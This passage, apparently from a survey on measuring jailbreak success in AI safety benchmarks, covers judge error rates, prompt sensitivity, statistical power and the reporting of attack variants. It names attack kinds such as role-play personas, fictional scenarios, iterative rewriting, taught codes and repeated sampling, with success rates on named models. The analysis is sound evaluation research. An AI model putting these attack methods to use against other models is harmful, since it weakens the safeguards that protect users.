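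Which judge is stricter can depend on the attack. In the 150 translated cases, Nguyen and colleagues' language-model judge counted 4 successes, while their trained classifier counted 94. For an attack that uses a fictional scenario, the language model counted 56 and the classifier counted none. The study has no human labels, so it cannot show which judge was more accurate.

*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu et al., 2024) compares automated judges with human labels for 1,361 answers obtained with 17 jailbreak methods. On a scale from 0 to 1, searching for refusal phrases overstated success by an average of 0.48. The resulting ranking of the methods had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, so methods that people rated as weak tended to look strong. The team's own judge, which scores how specific and convincing an answer is, overstated success by 0.01, and its ranking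 had a correlation of 0.85 with the human one.

Newer judges do better, but a judge can have a high accuracy figure and still make many errors. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* tested six judges on 330 answers that were not refusals. People had labelled 73 of these as successful attacks. The JailbreakBench judge was 85.5% accurate, although labelling every answer a failed attack would have been 78% accurate. The published rates imply that it counted about 85 successes, about 30 of them wrongly, and missed 18 real ones. Its total was fairly close to 73 only because the two kinds of error partly cancelled, and they might not cancel with another wrapper. The best judge, JADES, divides each request into smaller questions before scoring the answer. It was 95.2% accurate and wrongly counted 3.9% of the failed attacks as successes.

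### Twelve versions of the judge's instructions

A language-model judge is sensitive to its prompt. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) collected one answer from each of six models to each of 400 HarmBench requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged the same answers with 12 different prompts. Half the prompts told it to assess each claim separately, and half told it to judge the answer as a whole. Within each group, half the prompts also gave the judge an expert persona. Each of the four combinations had three wordings, and all 12 prompts used the same definition of harm.

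The table shows how far the measured rate of harmful answers moved:

| Model that wrote the answers | Largest difference among all 12 prompts (points) | Largest difference from rewording alone (points) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 24.2 | 20.1 |
| GLM-5 | 18.6 | 14.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17.1 | 13.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 13.8 | 10.7 |
| MiniMax M2 | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |

Rewording mattered much more than the planned differences between the prompts. Judging the answer as a whole raised the average rate by about 3 points, and leaving out the expert persona raised it by 1.5. In one pair of prompts, DeepSeek's rate was 20.3% with the instruction to "assess AI responses for potential harmfulness using rubric-based evaluation" and 37.5% with the instruction to "determine whether AI responses contain harmful content based on a rubric".

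The third wording gave the highest rate for DeepSeek in all four combinations. Zhang suggests that its description of the judge as a "seasoned content safety specialist" encouraged strictness, but the rates were just as high in the versions without a persona.

Copyright requests probably account for most of the variation in the overall rate across the judge prompts. Their measured rate varied by 39.6 points, while no other category's varied by more than 5.4. The overall rate, averaged over the six models, varied by about 12 points. Copyright requests make up a quarter of the 400 requests, so they could contribute about 10 of those points. People can reasonably disagree about whether a paraphrase of a protected text is harmful. For the other hazards, the wording of the judge's prompt seems to matter much less.

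Changing the prompt also changed the models' safety rankings. On average, two prompts ordered about one of the 15 pairs of models differently. When Zhang repeatedly resampled the requests, the order of GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet depended on the prompt in 83.6% of the samples. DeepSeek's last place was stable. The order of MiniMax and GPT-4.1 changed in 51.5% of the samples, although the paper also describes MiniMax's first place as stable.

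The study had no human labels, so it doesn't show which judge prompt is most accurate, and it used plain HarmBench requests without wrappers. But the judge's strictness affected the labels on some models' answers far more than others', so it could also affect the measured effects of some prompt components more than others. A tester can check this without generating new answers, by labeling the stored ones with several judge prompts and recalculating each component's effect.

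*ASSERT* (2026), a method for auditing AI systems, found that rerunning an identical test changed its rates by only a few points. Larger changes came most consistently from replacing the judge model.

### Checking a judge against people

If people label a sample of the answers, a tester can estimate the judge's error rates and correct for them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes this approach and adds confidence intervals that include the uncertainty in the human-labelled sample. Rearranging the earlier formula gives the correction:

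true rate = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For the invented example, this gives (10.8 − 2) / (90 − 2) = 10% for plain requests and (19.8 − 12) / (90 − 12) = 10% for role-play, so the false effect disappears. If the tester instead estimates a single FPR of 7% for all answers, the corrected rates are 4.6% and 15.4%, and the false effect grows from 9 points to almost 11. The tester therefore needs separate error rates for each condition.

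These estimates can require a lot of labelling. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that corrections become unstable when the human-labelled sample is small. If the 12% for role-play came from 100 safe answers, its 95% interval would be about 6% to 18%, and the corrected failure rate could be from 2% to 17%.

The judge error rates published for the October 2026 MLCommons benchmark cannot be used to correct its results. On a set of human-labelled answers, the judge missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. Maple and colleagues accepted many false alarms in order to miss fewer unsafe answers. A judge with these error rates would produce a failure rate of at least 37.9% for any system, even a perfectly safe one, but the benchmark's overall rates were only 11.08% for plain requests and 18.65% under attack. The judge must therefore have flagged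 a much smaller share of the safe answers in the benchmark itself.

The labelled set has 859 answers based on only 15 requests, and its mix of answers may be unusually hard to judge. The team also used this set to choose among candidate judges, which tends to make the chosen judge's error rates look lower than they are.

Nine people independently labelled the same 40 answers. Their agreement was 0.88 on whether an answer was unsafe, but only 0.54 on whether it treated the harmful behaviour as acceptable and 0.63 on whether it gave usable help. People can therefore agree that an answer is unsafe but disagree about why. A single person labelled nearly all the remaining answers, so agreement on those is unknown.

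High consistency doesn't show that a judge is accurate either, because a judge can make the same mistake every time. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) recommends reporting how often the judge wrongly passes and wrongly fails answers, judged against trusted labels. A test of prompt components should report both rates separately for each wrapper. This matters because, under the worst-case bounds for the role-play experiment, doubtful labels alone could reverse the sign of the persona's effect.

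### Several wordings for each component

A tester who compares a plain request with the same request plus a locksmith persona measures the effect of that persona's particular wording. Another wording with the same meaning might have a different effect, and testing more requests with the first wording would not show this.

Suppose that different wordings of a persona have effects with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points. Even with unlimited requests, the average effect would have this much uncertainty:

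| Number of wordings | Standard error (points) | Typical 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | Cannot be estimated |
| 3 | 3.5 | ±15 |
| 15 | 1.5 | ±3 |

The interval is very wide with three wordings because three texts give a poor estimate of how much results vary between wordings. Three are enough to reveal a serious problem, but not to support precise claims about personas in general. The earlier example used three wordings and five sampled answers for each prompt. Using 15 wordings with one answer each would require the same number of answers and give a much better estimate of the effect of wording, provided that all 15 texts express the same persona. Neutral replacement texts should vary too, because a single odd control text could affect every comparison.

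### Answers to the same request

In that example, each combination of components receives 3,000 answers, but these come from only 200 requests with 15 answers each. If a model always refuses one request and always answers another, asking each of them 15 times adds little information. A standard formula gives the equivalent number of independent answers:

effective number = N / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

N is the total number of answers, m is the number per request, and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same request. If ρ is 0.3, the 3,000 answers give about as much statistical precision as 577 independent ones, and the 95% interval around a failure rate of 20% widens from ±1.4 to ±3.3 percentage points.

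The correlation helps when a tester compares two versions of the same requests. A request that is easy to refuse in one version tends to be easy to refuse in the other, so subtracting one result from the other cancels much of the variation between requests.

Gringras found that a scaffold with simple tools lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points, and calculated the 95% interval for this change in two ways. Treating the answers with and without the scaffold as independent gives −1.7 to +0.2 points. Keeping the answers to each question together gives −1.2 to −0.2, which excludes zero. For the second interval, Gringras repeatedly drew a random sample of whole questions, each with all its answers, and recalculated the difference. The same method works for prompt components if each draw keeps a request together with all its wordings and combinations.

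### How many answers an interaction needs

Interactions are harder to measure than main effects. A balanced test of a persona and a scenario, each present or absent, has four cells. If each cell has n independent answers and the same failure rate p, each measured rate has a variance of p(1 − p)/n.

The interaction adds two of these rates and subtracts the other two, so its variance is 4p(1 − p)/n. A main effect also adds two rates and subtracts two, but the result is halved, so its variance is a quarter as large. The interaction's standard error is therefore twice the main effect's, and measuring it with the same precision takes four times as many answers.

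For an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level, the effect must be about 2.8 times its standard error. At a failure rate of about 20%, a 5-point interaction needs

n = 4 × 0.20 × 0.80 × (2.8 / 0.05)² ≈ 2,000 answers per cell.

Other sizes need approximately:

| Size of effect (points) | Answers per cell for a main effect | Answers per cell for an interaction |
|---|---|---|
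| 5 | 500 | 2,000 |
| 10 | 125 | 500 |
| 20 | 30 | 125 |

Detecting an interaction half as large as a main effect takes 16 times as many answers as detecting the main effect. Even small tests can easily detect very large interactions, such as the 35-point interaction between the scenario and the closing instructions in the role-play experiment, but a small test that finds no interaction rules out only large ones.

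With five components, the tester can estimate each interaction using the answers from all 32 combinations, so 8,000 independent answers (250 per combination) would be enough to detect an average interaction of 5 points. But five components form ten pairs, and testing each pair at the 5% level would give about a 40% chance of at least one false positive if none of them interacted. The tester should name the most important interactions in advance or use a stricter threshold.

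These figures don't include any gain from pairing. To get that gain, the tester calculates the interaction separately for each request and averages the results. The standard error is the standard deviation of those results divided by the square root of the number of requests. With 200 requests, a 5-point interaction is detectable if the standard deviation is at most about 25 points, which the tester can check with a small pilot test.

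### Generalizability theory

A precise result may still apply only to the benchmark that produced it. Generalizability theory, a method from educational testing, estimates how consistent scores would be if the test used different questions, raters or conditions. It divides the variation in scores among these sources and their interactions.

For the main scaffold experiment, with its six models and four benchmarks, Gringras reports the following division:

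| Source | Share of variation |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | 15.1% |
| Model × benchmark | 1.9% |
| Model | 1.5% |
| Scaffold × benchmark | 1.5% |
| Model × scaffold | 0.5% |
| Scaffold | 0.5% |
| Everything else | 77.6% |

"Everything else" is large because each answer either passes or fails, and questions within a benchmark differ in difficulty. The benchmark's share is unsurprising because the four benchmarks test different behaviours and define a safe answer differently. A benchmark that is harder for every model does not by itself change which model looks safest, but an interaction between model and benchmark can change the order.

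The *generalizability coefficient*, G, summarises how reliably a test ranks models:

G = V / (V + E)

V is the variance of the models' true average scores, and E is the error variance from using a limited set of benchmarks and scaffolds. At a value of 1, the ranking would stay the same whichever benchmarks and scaffolds of the same kinds the tester drew, while at 0 the average scores would not reflect any lasting differences between models.

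Gringras calculated a G of 0.251 for the five models with results on all four benchmarks. The published figures imply a standard deviation of about 2.6 points among the models' true averages and an error of about 4.5 points in each measured average. Using 12 benchmarks and 8 scaffolds would raise the expected G to 0.51.

The 95% interval for G runs from 0 to 0.879, mainly because five models are too few to show how much models differ in general. The estimate also depends on the analysis. It is 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark and 0.37 with a method that can include the sixth model. Both of these intervals also start at zero.

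These results are a good reason not to approve or reject a model based on this combined score. The interval also includes values that would indicate good reliability, so the results don't show that the score is useless. The 0.5% for scaffolds also hides large effects on particular models. For example, DeepSeek's TruthfulQA score varied by 47.5 points depending on the scaffold.

The study also didn't vary personas, scenarios or wordings within a benchmark, so its G doesn't directly measure how reliably one can estimate a prompt component's effect. A tester could measure that reliability with the same method by treating requests, wordings and judges as the sources of variation. Maple and colleagues describe their benchmark as a first step of this kind, meant to show which parts of the process need larger samples. They found that human labels varied less between annotators than between the AI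 systems that wrote the answers, so they plan to label answers from more systems.

### Mean, best and combined success

Many jailbreak methods have adjustable settings, and researchers often report only the setting that worked best. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, propose reporting three figures for a set of variants: the mean success rate, the best variant's rate, and *union coverage*, the share of requests on which at least one variant succeeds. They also define a sensitivity measure:

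sensitivity = (best − mean) / best

A value near 0 means that the variants perform alike, and a value near 1 means that the best result is far from typical. The researchers tested two kinds of attack on 100 HarmBench requests. In one, a second model repeatedly rewrites the request, and in the other, the attacker teaches the target model a code:

| Attack and target model | Variants | Mean | Best | Union coverage | Sensitivity |
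|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting, Mistral-7B | 9 | 39.7% | 69% | 88% | 0.43 |
| Rewriting, Qwen3-0.6B | 9 | 51.6% | 75% | 93% | 0.31 |
| Code, Mistral-7B | 36 | 15.9% | 81% | 100% | 0.80 |
| Code, Qwen3-0.6B | 36 | 7.1% | 52% | 85% | 0.86 |
| Code, Llama-3.1-8B | 36 | 2.7% | 17% | 43% | 0.84 |

The best rate is a poor guide to the rest. But the mean depends on which variants testers include, and adding many ineffective ones lowers the mean and raises the sensitivity measure. Many of the code variants, for example, never succeeded on Mistral-7B. Testers should therefore choose the variants and their weights in advance, as with combinations of prompt components.

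Union coverage can only rise as testers add variants, partly because each one is another attempt. The results therefore do not establish the researchers' conclusion that the variants are complementary, meaning that they succeed on different requests. If all 36 code variants had succeeded independently on Llama-3.1-8B at the mean rate of 2.7%, union coverage would have been over 60%, compared with the observed 43%. As a control, running the best variant 36 times would show how much of the increase comes from repetition alone.

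The judge's false alarms accumulate too. If a model answers a request safely in all 32 combinations of five components, and the judge independently flags 2% of safe answers, there is about a 48% chance that at least one answer is flagged and the request counts as a success. Nguyen and colleagues gave Llama 2 the same 50 unaltered requests 100 times each. Every request had at least one success when the answers were searched for refusal phrases, and half did when a language model judged them.

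The highest measured failure rate is also biased upwards. If 32 combinations all had a true failure rate of 20%, and the tester collected 200 independent answers for each, the highest measured rate would typically be about 26%. Retesting the combination with the highest rate on new requests would remove this bias.

### Comparing rates from different studies

Chouldechova and colleagues set out two conditions for meaningfully comparing attack success rates from different tests. The tests must aim to measure comparable quantities, and each must measure its own quantity accurately.

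Many published comparisons do not meet the first condition. In one that Chouldechova and colleagues examine, a method that varied the model's settings had a success rate of 89% and a competing attack had 31%, but the first method had 392 attempts per request and the second had one. Even rare failures become likely over 392 attempts. They also sent 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, with very random word choice, and at least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the requests. An earlier study had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods on the same model and requests, also with about 50 attempts. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but much of the jailbreak method's apparent success could have come from repetition.

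Changing the number of attempts can reverse a ranking. On Vicuna, Nguyen and colleagues' rewriting attack led a fictional-scenario attack by 32 points when it had up to 25 attempts per request and the other attack had one. When both had at most five, the rewriting attack trailed by 50 points. The change also reduced the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of attempts may not explain the whole reversal.

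The second condition can fail because of the requests as well as the judge. One category in the 160-request set was supposed to contain political requests that violate OpenAI's policy, but Chouldechova and colleagues found that only one of its ten requests clearly did. Seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed. A high "attack success rate" on such requests is weak evidence that a model is unsafe.

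Measuring a component's effect within each study removes only some of these differences. A persona can add few failures because the model already answers many of the plain requests. Studies should therefore report the failure rate on plain requests, the number of attempts and the judge's errors in each condition, and keep every answer. Another team can then compare two studies by applying a single judge to both sets of answers, or by counting only the first attempt at each request. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their comparison because existing records were not detailed enough.
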